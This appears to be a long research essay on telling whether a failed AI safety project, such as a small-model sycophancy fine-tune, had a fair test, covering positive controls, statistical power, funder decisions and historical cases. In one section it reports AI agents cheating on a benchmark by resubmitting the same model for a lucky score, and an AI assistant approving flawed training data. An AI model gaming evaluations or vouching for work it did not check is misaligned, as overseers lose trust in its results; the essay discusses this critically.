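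Tone balancing changes only the data. A fellow could write excellent conversations and still find almost no effect because ordinary fine-tuning makes poor use of them. The choice of benchmark could also hide an effect, since the best method that used only fine-tuning and freely chosen data closed 37% of the gap on one measure of sycophancy but about 1% on another. There was only one run of each kind, all on the same small model, so the exact figures could change substantially if the runs were repeated.

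### When a good method certainly exists

A failure is easier to interpret if someone knows there is something to find. In Zhong and colleagues' power-grid task, two of the four runs missed the better training objective, but the other two found it. Someone who saw only the weaker runs might have concluded that the task allowed only routine engineering.

Social bias is a similar case. All four human ideas scored zero, but Chen and colleagues' agents eventually found a method that closed 60% of the gap. It also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Abandoning the whole direction after the four zeros would have been a mistake, even if all four ideas were bad.

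### AI assistants that weaken a test

Newcomers increasingly rely on AI models to write their code, so the quality of a test depends partly on the model. This could narrow the gap between newcomers and experts, since both can use the same model, but it also means a test can fail without the researcher noticing.

In Bansal and colleagues' study, for example, one run stopped early. A fellow who had left the work to the model and saw only the final score might never learn that the idea had not been tested.

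Suppose hidden faults of this kind reduced the share of newcomers' tests that work from 27% to 17%. The tests' sensitivity would fall from 0.25 to about 0.18, and a failure would lower confidence in an idea from 20% to 18% instead of 16%. That change is small for one idea, but it would matter more if assistants were worse at some kinds of research than at others, because ideas in the areas where they are weaker would fail more often than equally good ideas elsewhere.

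Agents can also produce false successes. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. The researchers had built a system to look for cheating, which a fellow working alone probably wouldn't have.

Having a second team test an idea doesn't fully separate the idea from its execution if both teams use the same AI assistant. If a newcomer and a veteran both let one model write the training code, the same hidden mistake may give them both a null result. Their failures would then be much less independent than the difference in their experience suggests.

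## Telling from a project's record whether the idea had a fair test

A team's experience is only indirect evidence of how well it ran a test. Someone with the code, the conversations and the trained model can often check that directly. The aim is to find out whether the idea had a *fair test*, one that would probably have shown an effect if the idea had been good.

### Did the setup find a known effect?

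A *positive control* is a known effect that the same setup should reproduce if the setup works. PCI Registered Reports, a service that reviews study plans before researchers collect data, gives the example of a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth. If the instruments had found no signs of life here, finding none on another planet would have meant very little.

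The tone-balancing fellow could run the same training script on data that other researchers have already used to reduce sycophancy. If the rate again stays at 62%, the setup is almost certainly at fault. If it drops to 45%, a gross error such as training on the wrong lines becomes unlikely.

A measure can fail its positive control without anything looking wrong. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how far a direction in a model's internal activity overlaps with directions linked to moral content. Other moral directions served as the positive control and should have scored high. At the point where one model decides whether to refuse a request, they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 needed to beat random directions. A low score for refusal there would have looked like evidence that refusal has little to do with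 morality, even though the measure could not have detected a connection.

The known effect should also be about as hard to find as the one in question. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested a popular tool for splitting a model's activity into readable features, using artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four versions recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Real models may be easier or harder, but a fellow who looked for a "confident tone" feature with such a tool and found none would have learned little about whether the model has one.

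Some projects include a positive control by accident. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025), a newcomer describes training small models to memorize random true-or-false facts. The models stored about two bits per parameter, which the newcomer later learned was a standard result. The finding was disappointing as a discovery, but it is decent evidence that the setup worked.

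### Did the training change its target?

Drug companies have the same problem. Morgan, Van Der Graaf and colleagues (2012), in *Can the flow of medicines be improved?*, reviewed 44 Pfizer programs that had reached the second phase of human trials. In 43% of cases, they could not tell whether the trial had adequately tested the drug's mechanism. Zhu (2021), in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, describes the three things Morgan and colleagues looked for: evidence that the drug reached the right place in the body, bound to its target and had the intended pharmacological effect there. Eight of the 14 programs that had all three kinds of evidence advanced to the next phase, compared with none of the 12 that had partial or no evidence.

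Pfizer may have studied its most promising drugs more thoroughly, so those figures don't prove that the checks improve a drug's chances. But even a large, experienced company often couldn't tell whether an idea was bad or just hadn't been tested.

In the tone balancing project, the fellow can check two things before measuring sycophancy. The first is whether the model learned from the training conversations, which can be tested on new conversations of the same kind. If it didn't, the training was faulty or too weak. The second is whether the model now relies less on tone, which can be tested by giving it the same false statements in confident and hesitant wording. If the model passes both checks but is still as sycophantic as before, the result casts doubt on the mentor's theory as well as the method.

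The fellow should also measure the effect of tone before training, because training can't reduce a model's reliance on tone if the model never relied on it. Zhu cites a review of 87 trials of drugs for cognitive impairment in schizophrenia, only ten of which required patients to have an objectively measured impairment. Many of the others may have tested drugs on patients who had little impairment to treat.

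A check is useful only if a broken test would fail it. Falling training error is a poor check because the error also falls when the model is training on the wrong lines. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example. Researchers often check whether a simplified model of a physical system can predict its own future. A "model" that replaces every state with zero passed this check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because zero is easy to predict. It failed on all 129 when the check was whether it preserved measurements of the original system.

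### Were the baselines and settings adequate?

When a project fails, the first thing to check is how hard the team tried to make the new method work. If they tried only one learning rate and one amount of data, the test was probably weak. If they tried three learning rates and between 1,000 and 16,000 conversations, and sycophancy never changed, poor settings are less likely to explain the failure.

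Baselines matter more when a project succeeds. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some of the components at random. These versions did about as well as the trained ones, scoring 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing the model's behavior. Without this comparison, the trained autoencoders' scores would have looked impressive.

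### Could the test have detected a useful effect?

Suppose the fellow measured sycophancy with 200 questions before training and another 200 after. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 14 percentage points, and would miss most smaller falls. With 4,000 questions each time, it would have the same chance of detecting a fall of 3 points. If a 5-point fall would be useful, a null result from 200 questions could come from either a useful idea or a useless one.

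A team can also measure this by planting an artificial effect in its data. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) did so with defenses for AI agents. For one agent, the analysis detected a planted 2-point effect 27.6% of the time, a 3-point effect 65% of the time, and a 5-point effect every time. The fellow could change a known share of the model's answers from agreement to correction and check whether the analysis detects the change.

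The fellow needs several training runs to know how much of a 1-point change is noise. More questions don't make up for having only one run, because the next run might come out differently.

### Was it still the same idea?

A project's implementation can drift from its plan when the work gets difficult. Trehan and Chopra (2026) found this to be a recurring problem in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, in which they had AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three of the attempts failed during implementation or evaluation.

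People also replace an idea with one that is easier to test. Suppose balanced conversations are slow to write, so the fellow uses only ones where the confident speaker is wrong. That would teach the model to distrust confident people, which is a different idea, so a failure would be evidence about that idea rather than the original one.

To check for drift, a reviewer can compare the original proposal with the final code and read a hundred of the conversations. Reading them directly is important because one MATS fellow found in early 2026 that an AI assistant would approve training data in which the replies talked about the desired trait without showing it.

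PCI Registered Reports expects researchers to consult it before changing an approved procedure. That is probably too strict for a ten-week project, where changing course is often sensible, but writing a dated note of each change would take a minute.

### Why did the work stop?

Most abandoned clinical trials stop for reasons that have little to do with the treatment. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons given for 28,561 halted trials. They found that 7.6% had stopped because of negative results and 36.7% because they had recruited too few patients. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 367 terminated trials in Germany and California, of which 66% had stopped for non-scientific reasons, 22% had stopped for scientific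 ones, and 10% gave no reason.

The stated reason for stopping may be incomplete, though. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that trials halted for lack of patients also had weaker genetic evidence that the drug should work. Trials halted by the COVID-19 pandemic, which was unrelated to the drug's merits, did not show this pattern. The researchers suspect that some teams had lost confidence in the treatment even though they gave another reason for stopping.

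A researcher who writes "we ran out of time" may have stopped partly because the early results were discouraging. The newcomer in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* stopped work on a new kind of autoencoder partly because its features didn't seem good enough to justify more time, and partly because of other commitments. A project that stops for such mixed reasons is weak evidence against the idea.

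### What people say about their own failures

*Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* is by a software engineer who got little done at MATS in its early years. The mentor's projects weren't ready when the participants arrived, and the engineer spent time on mathematics that would have been better spent on engineering. The engineer and another participant also took a day or two to test whether step-by-step reasoning made GPT-3 better at deception. It did, but the mentor asked them not to publish. An outsider would have seen a project with no output and could not have known that a quick test had worked.

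The engineer blames both personal mistakes and circumstances, and advises others to consider their situation before blaming themselves. The advice is kind and often right, but it isn't enough to tell whether an idea was good.

The organizer of a five-week program on the hardest parts of alignment blamed its failure on "largely fixable mistakes". The program started two weeks late, and only about 15 of the 298 people who signed up took part. The organizer had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, lost several days to custom reviewing software, and found the research guides much harder to write than expected. These details are specific enough to be convincing, but someone who plans to run the program again has a reason to prefer fixable causes. Too few people took part for anyone to tell whether the approach would have worked.

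Members of the same team can disagree about why a project failed. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) covers a year of theoretical work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that produced little. Kwa blames inexperience, their mentor's unusual methods and poor communication, but also says of the slow progress that "maybe there wasn't anything to find". Jeremy Gillen agrees that the project failed to solve any part of alignment, but thinks the mentor did a good job and finds it odd that Kwa complains about a lack of concrete problems. The team dropped several directions as intractable or irrelevant, and Kwa says they learned very little from doing so. Most of the checks in this section would not have helped, because they need an experiment to inspect.

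Established groups have the same disagreements. Redwood Research tried to make a language model reliable by training it on inputs designed to make it fail. Critics called the disappointing result unsurprising after almost a decade of similar failures. One of the project's advisors replied that the problem was well chosen but the execution was at fault, partly because the team had spent weeks stuck on something already known in the literature.

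People who explain why a project failed often have a stake in the explanation. A mentor may want to protect the idea, while a fellow applying for jobs may prefer to blame the idea rather than their own work. Their explanations are most useful as suggestions about what to check. Anyone can confirm that a program started late, but the claim that the idea was sound needs independent evidence.

### Two records of the same project

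The fellow's write-up gave sycophancy as 62% before training and 61% after. Here are two invented records that both fit it:

| What the reviewer checks | Broken test | Fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy after training on data known to reduce it | 62%, no change | 45% |
| Correct replies in fresh balanced conversations | 55% before, 55% after | 55% before, 88% after |
| Extra agreement with confident users | 16 points before, 16 after | 16 points before, 13 after |
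| Settings tried | One | Three learning rates, 1,000 to 16,000 conversations |
| Questions and training runs | 200 questions, one run | 4,000 questions, five runs |
| Conversations that match the proposal | Not checked | 96 of 100 sampled |
| Reason for stopping | Program ended | Planned tests finished |

In the broken test, the model learned nothing, even from data that should have worked, so the verdict is *not tested* and confidence in tone balancing should stay at 20%.

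In the fair test, the model learned from the conversations, and the result rules out a fall in sycophancy of more than about 3 points. Tone balancing was *fairly tested in this setting*, which was a small open model, ordinary fine-tuning and up to 16,000 conversations. Confidence in the idea should drop to 5% for that setting, the figure given earlier for a test known to have worked, and by less for larger models or other training methods.

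One of the two grades for the remaining cases is *weakly tested*. It would apply if the fellow had used only 200 questions and skipped the positive control, but the model had clearly learned from the conversations. Confidence should then end up between 5% and 20%.

If the extra agreement with confident users had fallen from 16 points to 1 while sycophancy stayed at 61%, the verdict would be *mechanism contradicted*. That would be worse news for the mentor, because it would count against any idea based on the same theory, such as removing confident errors from the training text. The fair test in the table counts mainly against tone balancing itself. A contradicted mechanism might still hold in another model.

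*VERITAS* (2026) describes an AI system that tests hypotheses about medical images. Its benchmark similarly separates false hypotheses from those with too little data and those that nobody could test with the available data. The system produced correct evidence for true hypotheses only 58–65% of the time, largely because doing so requires code that works from start to finish.

### How much a newcomer's clean record should count

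Once it is clear that a test worked, it matters much less who ran it. The remaining doubt is whether a broken test could have passed the checks. Suppose 80% of working tests leave a record that passes, and take the earlier figures for newcomers and experienced teams. Starting from 20%, confidence in the idea after a failure would be:

| What is known about the record | Newcomers | Experienced team |
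|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked it | 16% | 7% |
| It passes, and 10% of broken tests would too | 9% | 5% |
| It passes, and 2% of broken tests would too | 6% | 5% |
| It is missing or doesn't pass | 19% | 12% |

A newcomer's project record that passes strict checks is almost as good evidence of a fair test as an expert's. Experience still matters when the checks are looser, because a larger share of newcomers' passing records than experts' come from broken tests.

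One objection to this method is that inexperienced teams also keep poor records, so it fails where people need it most. Many failures will indeed never get a clear verdict. A commenter on *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* pointed out that its projects, which all had write-ups and code, had got further than most failed projects do. Even so, the code for one of them was in a private repository.

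But a poor record is still informative, because it means the failure should hardly count against the idea. Even if only half of newcomers' working tests left a record that passes, a failure with a poor record would lower confidence only to 18%. If the team has kept its files, a reviewer can also run some checks later. For example, measuring the effect of tone on a saved model might take an afternoon.

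People could also abuse the checks by inventing a new one whenever a favorite idea fails. PCI Registered Reports requires researchers to specify such checks before they know the results, and to choose ones that don't depend on the main hypothesis. A mentor and fellow could write theirs down in the first week.

Even a perfect record can't show that a better experiment existed if nobody thought of it. The two AI runs that missed the better training objective on the power-grid task could have passed every check here, and so could a fellow who considered only ordinary fine-tuning. An expert might have thought of an alternative, which is the main reason to give an expert's clean record slightly more weight.

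## How funders and researchers come to treat one failure as a verdict

Most people who hear about a failed project don't have its files or a free afternoon to check them. They hear a sentence or two from a colleague, which tends to leave out the details that would show how much the failure means.

### From "no effect" to "that has been tried"

The tone-balancing result could travel like this, among people who start with 20% confidence in the idea:

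| Stage | What people hear | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The fellow's write-up | A beginner trained a small model in a ten-week project, and sycophancy went from 62% to 61% | 16% |
| A remark by the mentor | "We tried tone balancing and it didn't work" | 12% |
| Advice to a new applicant | "A good team already tested that" | 7% |
| A note in a funder's files | "Changing the training data doesn't fix sycophancy" | The note no longer mentions the idea |

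Confidence can fall from 16% to 12% without anyone making a mistake. The mentor's remark is true but leaves out who ran the test. The drop to 7% is a mistake, because somebody who wasn't told who ran the test assumed it was a strong team. By the last row, people are blaming the whole research direction for the failure.

Repetition makes this worse. Someone who hears the mentor's remark from three people and mistakes it for three separate failures would lower their estimate from 20% to 4%.

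A fuller report would prevent much of this, but writing one takes time. The critics of Redwood Research's reliability project estimated that a write-up takes 10–20% of a project's time, which would be 36 to 72 hours for a 360-hour project. A fellow with a null result and a new job will probably write only a page. The same critics said that Redwood had never published a significant part of its research, and they suspected this was partly because the work was weak. Holding back weak work is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders to guess why a group dropped a topic.

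Hardly anyone has a reason to test a failed idea again. The fellow who tried it has moved on, and the mentor has plenty of other ideas. Next year's fellow needs something to show employers and would rather be the first to test an idea. If a repeat also finds nothing, that fellow will have spent ten weeks confirming a result everyone already believed.

### Zollman's model of two methods

A good idea can lose all its supporters even when everyone hears every result in full and reasons correctly. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the old one. Doctors understand the old treatment well, so further work on it provides no evidence about the new one. Each researcher works on whichever treatment they think is better. They start with probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and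 0.66 that the new one is better, so only the last two test the new treatment.

Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, a likelihood ratio of 0.67. After both results, the four researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody is above one half, so nobody tests the new treatment again, and no new evidence can correct the error. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most confident researcher hadn't heard about the colleague's result, they would have stayed at 0.56 and run another test.

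The same thing can happen with a funder who backs only ideas with at least a 10% chance of being good. If the funder gives an idea a 12% chance, one failure by a newcomer correctly lowers that to 9.7%, and the funder rejects the idea. With a sensitivity of 0.25, the funder would reject three quarters of the good ideas that start at 12% in this way.

Zollman then simulated some groups of researchers in which everyone saw everyone's results, and others in which each person saw only those of two neighbors. The less connected groups were slower but settled on the better method more often. Zollman also looked at groups of six in which only one person was still testing the better method. A round later, fully connected groups were almost three times as likely as groups with the most reliable arrangement to have nobody testing it.

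Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a much wider range of settings and found that the benefit of sharing less mostly disappears. Zollman's simulations had compared a method that works 50% of the time with one that works 50.1% of the time. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the gap between connected and sparse groups was under two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time. At 52.5% and above, there was no gap. Larger groups did well however they communicated. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original 0.1-point difference between methods, connected groups found the better method in 99.1% of runs and sparse groups found it in every run, but sparse groups took 1,977 rounds on average, while connected groups took 20.

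So sharing less helps only when there are few researchers, each collects little data at a time, and the two methods are nearly equal. A neglected alignment idea clearly meets the first two conditions, since one or two people work on it and each produces a single result. The third is harder to judge. Nearly equal methods matter in the model because they are hard to tell apart, and a test with a sensitivity of 0.25 also makes a good idea hard to tell from a bad one. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real research communities resemble which version of the model.

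They also find it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. The better method survives just as well if some researchers stubbornly keep testing both, or if the field requires a minimum amount of evidence before dropping one. On this view, the tone-balancing fellow should publish the null result, and readers should be slower to act on it.

### Did one bad study end the bacterial theory of ulcers?

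Zollman later illustrated the model with research on stomach ulcers. Doctors blamed ulcers mainly on acid until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium that causes most of them. In the usual account, researchers had dropped the bacterial theory decades earlier because of one study. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but his method could not reliably detect the one that causes ulcers.

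The bacterial theory of ulcers had lost nearly all its followers before Palmer, so ulcers are a poor example of a weak test ending a good direction. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Acid came up in 145 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely included them in a list.

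The earlier history looks more like what may happen in alignment. In the early 20th century, one researcher blamed ulcers on a bacillus and another blamed them on streptococci that spread from the mouth. Both had the wrong microbe, and other laboratories couldn't reproduce their findings. Later researchers kept finding bacteria in stomachs but assumed the bacteria played no part in causing ulcers. The earlier failures may have helped discredit the search for a bacterial cause, which was the right direction, but Radomski and colleagues don't claim to know how much they mattered. Surgeons also had an operation that reduced acid and seemed to work, and many doctors had come to believe that stress caused ulcers.

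Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will find a better example of Zollman's effect. They argue that when a flawed result spreads widely, it also reaches people who can spot the flaw, which usually leads to a controversy in which some researchers keep working on the theory. This is a fair point about famous studies, but tone balancing is less protected, because a fellow's one-page write-up may never reach anyone who cares enough to argue with it.

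### Money, staff and attention

Funders of AI safety have a lot of money and few people to decide where it goes. In March 2026, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, spent twenty minutes roughly estimating that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend such grants. They expected the grants to total more than $1 billion in 2026, which would be $17 million to $33 million for each grantmaker.

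Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, made 226 public grants for AI safety in 2025, worth about $400 million in total, or about $1.8 million each on average. According to a survey of funders, it was expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. The stipend and compute for one MATS fellow come to $43,200, so a second test of tone balancing would cost very little by comparison. But it would also need somebody's attention, which is scarce. The former grantmaker regularly saw proposals that looked good enough get turned down, or wait too long, because nobody had time to assess them. A grantmaker that short of time is unlikely to read the code from a failed ten-week project before forming an opinion of the idea.

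Applicants also get little room to explain a past failure. Applications to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40 million for technical research, began with a 300-word expression of interest. Someone who wanted to repeat the tone-balancing test would have had to use some of those words to explain why the earlier failure didn't settle the matter. Open Philanthropy also admitted that its list of 21 research areas was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems.

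### Why one fund turned down AI Safety Camp

Grantmakers judge people and plans together. The former grantmaker considers it a core skill to judge whether a particular team will succeed with a plan, as well as whether the plan makes sense on paper.

For example, AI Safety Camp applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, for money to run an upcoming edition, probably the online one in 2023. Oliver Habryka recommended against the grant and publicly explained why. Habryka mostly assessed the research leads and their teams, and was unexcited by almost all of the leads and their chosen directions. The leads also seemed markedly worse than in earlier years, so the good record of past camps was not much reassurance. Habryka considered funding only the teams that did look exciting, but decided there were too few of them.

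This decision was careful, and it was based on the plans for the new camp rather than the results of earlier ones. But it is almost no evidence about any single idea, because a good idea with a weak lead would have counted against the camp, and even the projects Habryka liked got no money from this grant.

Before that explanation appeared, the organizers had only a short reply to pass on to donors. In it, Habryka guessed that he was not very interested in most of the projects, or in the camp's work on stopping the development of uncontrollable AI. A donor who heard only this would have learned that an expert disliked the ideas, but not about his concern with the people leading the projects or his comparison with earlier years.

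Other people then drew conclusions from the lack of funding. One commenter saw a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. Another, who had reached a different decision about the camp, said that getting or failing to get a grant is only weak evidence because the field has so few funders. As a result, one person's judgment can look like the opinion of the whole field.

### Reading too much into results

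Funders can too easily draw firm conclusions about a direction from very few projects. Suppose a funder thinks a direction is equally likely to be ordinary, with 20% of its ideas good, or empty, with none. Newcomers test one idea and fail. They would fail 91% of the time in an ordinary direction and 95% of the time in an empty one, so the funder's probability that the direction is ordinary should fall only from 50% to 49%. Five failures on five different ideas should lower it only to 45%. A funder who gives up on the direction at that point is treating the failures as proof that it is empty, even though an ordinary direction would produce five failures in a row 62% of the time.

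That calculation assumes the ideas share only the direction. If all five depend on one theory and a sound test contradicts that theory, the funder should lose much more confidence.

Funders may also judge a decision by its outcome. By the same figures, a funder who makes ten sensible grants to newcomers should expect about nine to fail. If the funder blames the people who recommended those grants, they will learn to back mainstream ideas and experienced teams, which leaves even fewer good tests of neglected ideas. Hindsight can make the blame seem more justified. An advisor to Redwood's project argued that people can tell a convincing story about why any ambitious project was bound to fail, and that others had advised against many of the advisor's own most successful projects.

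A problem with one project can affect its whole field. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, found that after a journal retracts an article, related articles lose 5–10% of their citations and don't recover, and the field attracts fewer new articles and less funding. The loss of citations is smaller when the retracted article contained an honest mistake than when it involved fraud. In the 2012 version, Azoulay and colleagues suggested that scientists stay away to protect their reputations, though they could not rule out that scientists had learned that the field's foundations really were weak. A retraction is much more public and more damning than an ordinary null result from a fellowship project, so the null result probably has a smaller effect.

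### In the funder's defense

A funder deciding whether to renew the fellow's grant doesn't need to know whether tone balancing or the fellow was at fault. The grant pays for both together, and their last result is good evidence of how they will do next time. This reasoning holds as long as the same people want to test the same idea with the same resources. It no longer holds when an experienced team asks for money to test tone balancing, or when the fellow proposes a different idea, because either the researcher or the idea has changed. It also doesn't justify other people in treating the refusal as a judgment on the idea.

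Experts' reluctance to take up an idea can also be evidence. One experienced alignment researcher who mentors at MATS guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning start with some version of the same idea, training an AI to help with alignment. The mentor also guesses that most newcomers need about five years to reach something plausibly useful. The mentor admits that these impressions rest on very limited data, and some readers objected that these "bad ideas" are whole research topics. But if newcomers' ideas overlap this much, an expert who turns one down may have seen several similar ideas fail. Redwood's critics could similarly point to years of failed defenses by hundreds of other researchers, which is better evidence than Redwood's own result.

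How much the experts' reluctance should count depends on the reason for it. Suppose an expert who considers an idea turns down 95% of bad ones and 80% of good ones, because even good ideas rarely fit into a busy schedule. If five experts independently turned down tone balancing on its merits, and a newcomer's test then failed, confidence in the idea should drop from 20% to about 8%. If the five turned it down because they had heard that somebody already tried it, their decisions add no evidence beyond the newcomer's failure, and confidence should stay at 16%. Experts who have never heard of the idea, or who avoid it because a risky year could damage their careers, provide no evidence about it either. A funder could find out the reason by asking two or three of the experts.

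The best argument for leaving a failed idea alone is that even a correctly sized update puts it behind untested ideas that started out equally promising. An idea with a 20% chance of being good falls to 16% after a newcomer's failure, while the next untested idea is still at 20%. If the two would cost the same to test and matter equally, the funder should back the untested one, and keep doing so until no such ideas are left. The funder will lose some good ideas this way but find more overall. This argument depends on a large supply of equally promising ideas. An idea that started at 30% is still at 25% after the failure, so it should come before an untested idea at 20%. The first project may also have left code and data that make a second test cheaper.

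Continuing to pursue every idea also has drawbacks. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever keeps scientists working on different theories can also stop them from agreeing quickly on a successful one. If a method for reducing sycophancy clearly works, every extra month spent on failed alternatives delays its use.

### Small grants that preceded large successes

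People who want funders to take more chances on beginners often mention early grants that turned out well. For example, in 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and recent cohorts have had around a hundred fellows.

A newer example comes from Manifund, which gives individual researchers and others budgets to make grants from. In August 2023, four of them together gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research organization. Timaeus later merged with another organization, Resolution, and received $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. Manifund treats its early grant like an investor's stake and values it at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all such grants.

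Both cases show organizations growing, and they are good evidence that a small grant to an unproven group can be worth a lot. Neither began with a failed test, so they aren't evidence that failed ideas deserve another chance. Manifund was also raising money when it chose its examples, and it measures Timaeus's success by how much another funder later gave it.

In another of Manifund's examples, a PhD student and an undergraduate received $190,000 in January 2024 for work on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It became a standard benchmark for research on making models forget such knowledge, so junior researchers can evidently produce lasting work. Manifund also cites the makers of Neuronpedia, who received $2,500 in 2023. They began with a game and later built interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. They succeeded after changing their idea, so a funder who judged the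 original idea by that success would make the same mistake as one who blames an idea for its team's failure.

### The closest documented case

There seems to be no documented case of researchers or funders abandoning an alignment direction because a newcomer's project failed. The closest case is Redwood's project, although its team was better funded and more experienced than most fellows. The team trained a classifier to catch story continuations in which someone got hurt, aiming for a system that never produced one, but fell well short of that goal.

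A researcher on the project, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, wrote that the team had not demonstrated a negative result, because poor training choices could explain the failure. After publishing its paper, the team found that the classifier had never properly learned from the examples it was meant to learn from. For one kind of difficult example, 79% of the training examples were labeled as injurious, but the classifier rated more than 99% of the held-out examples as harmless. The researcher also regretted that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive.

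When a reader asked why the team was stopping if it knew what to fix, dmz replied that the team would learn faster from simpler tasks, and that making the changes would basically mean starting from scratch. According to an advisor, Redwood also stopped the work on simpler tasks after several months of slow progress. Another reader asked whether anyone planned to repeat the original project with the larger models that had since become available, but nobody replied.

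Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, was still keen on the problem in 2025, even though the idea seemed to have disappeared after a weak test. Its research guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), lists alternatives to adversarial training, the method Redwood had used, among the starred topics it most wanted to support. Open Philanthropy had lost faith in this standard method, which it said generalizes poorly and makes language models less capable. It also recommended the Redwood researcher's advice on designing the next attempt.

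Redwood had published a frank account of what went wrong, and its funder knew the organization well. A fellow with a one-page write-up has neither advantage, so tone balancing could fare much worse. This is an inference from how detail gets lost and how few people have a reason to look again. The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence against it, because an idea that people quietly drop leaves little to document. But there would also be no recorded cases if the harm were rare.

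## When and how to repeat the test with a stronger team

A funder who interprets the fellow's failure correctly still gives tone balancing a 16% chance of being a good idea. The funder then has to decide whether to pay an experienced team to repeat the test.

### Whether a repeat is worth the money

A repeat brings a benefit only if the idea is good and the team gets it to work:

expected gain = confidence × sensitivity × value of a good idea − cost

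Suppose the repeat costs $150,000 and the team has a sensitivity of 0.7. If the funder is 16% confident that the idea is good, the repeat has about an 11.5% chance of finding a good idea, so it is worth funding if finding one is worth more than about $1.3 million. A funder who treats the fellow's failure as if an experienced team had failed would be only 7% confident, and would need a good idea to be worth about $2.9 million.

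Between those two values, misreading the first failure reverses the decision. If a working method would be worth $2 million, the repeat has an expected gain of about $81,000, but the mistaken funder would calculate an expected loss of $48,000 and turn it down. Outside that range, the mistake doesn't change the decision. For example, a repeat is justified if the method would be worth $10 million but not if it would be worth $500,000, whichever confidence the funder uses. So the funder needs only a rough estimate of the value, unless it falls in or near that range.

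The idea's value should include only what the repeat adds. If another group would find the same method a year later, the repeat only makes it available a year sooner. At 16% confidence, the repeat also has about a 4% chance of producing a false success. If that led to $1 million of wasted follow-up work, the idea would have to be worth about $1.7 million, instead of $1.3 million, to justify the repeat.

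The $150,000 also excludes the value of what the experts would otherwise have done. If their other project would have been worth $100,000 more than it cost, repeating the test makes sense only if the idea is worth at least about $2.2 million, which rules out a $2 million idea. An untested idea with a 20% chance of success is also a better choice at the same price, unless the fellow's conversations and code would save the experts at least $26,000.

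AI agents could make repeats much cheaper. If an agent could repeat the test for $15,000, the repeat would be worth the cost for any idea worth more than about $230,000, even with a sensitivity of only 0.4.

### Four ways to follow up

A full repeat is only one of the options, and the funder can often learn something useful for much less. The costs here are invented:

| Follow-up | Cost | What it can show | Main weakness |
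|---|---|---|---|
| An expert reviews the first project | $5,000 | Whether the first test worked | Needs the project's files |
| An expert joins the original team | $60,000 | Whether the idea works in a better setup | Old mistakes may carry over |
| A new team does a full repeat | $150,000 | Whether the idea works in expert hands | May not explain the first failure |
| Newcomers and experts each test the new idea and an established one | $200,000 | How much the teams differ | Very noisy with so few tests |

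The review should usually come first. On the earlier figures, about 23% of newcomers' failures come from tests that worked, and these should lower confidence in the idea to 5%. The other 77% come from broken tests, which leave confidence at 20%. For a $2 million idea, a review that always identified broken tests correctly would be worth about $19,000, because it would save the funder from some pointless repeats. For a $1.2 million idea, it would be worth about $14,000, because the funder would pay for a repeat only if a review found that the first test was broken. Real reviewers make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits, but they are well above $5,000.

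A review may also make it unnecessary to repeat the test with a stronger team. If the expert finds that the model trained on the wrong lines, the fellow could correct the code and rerun it in a day or two.

Adding an expert to the original team keeps the people who know the code and care about the idea. It suits a funder who only wants to know whether tone balancing works. It is a poor way to learn whether experience matters, because the project also gets extra weeks, and the expert may accept the fellow's data and measurements without checking them.

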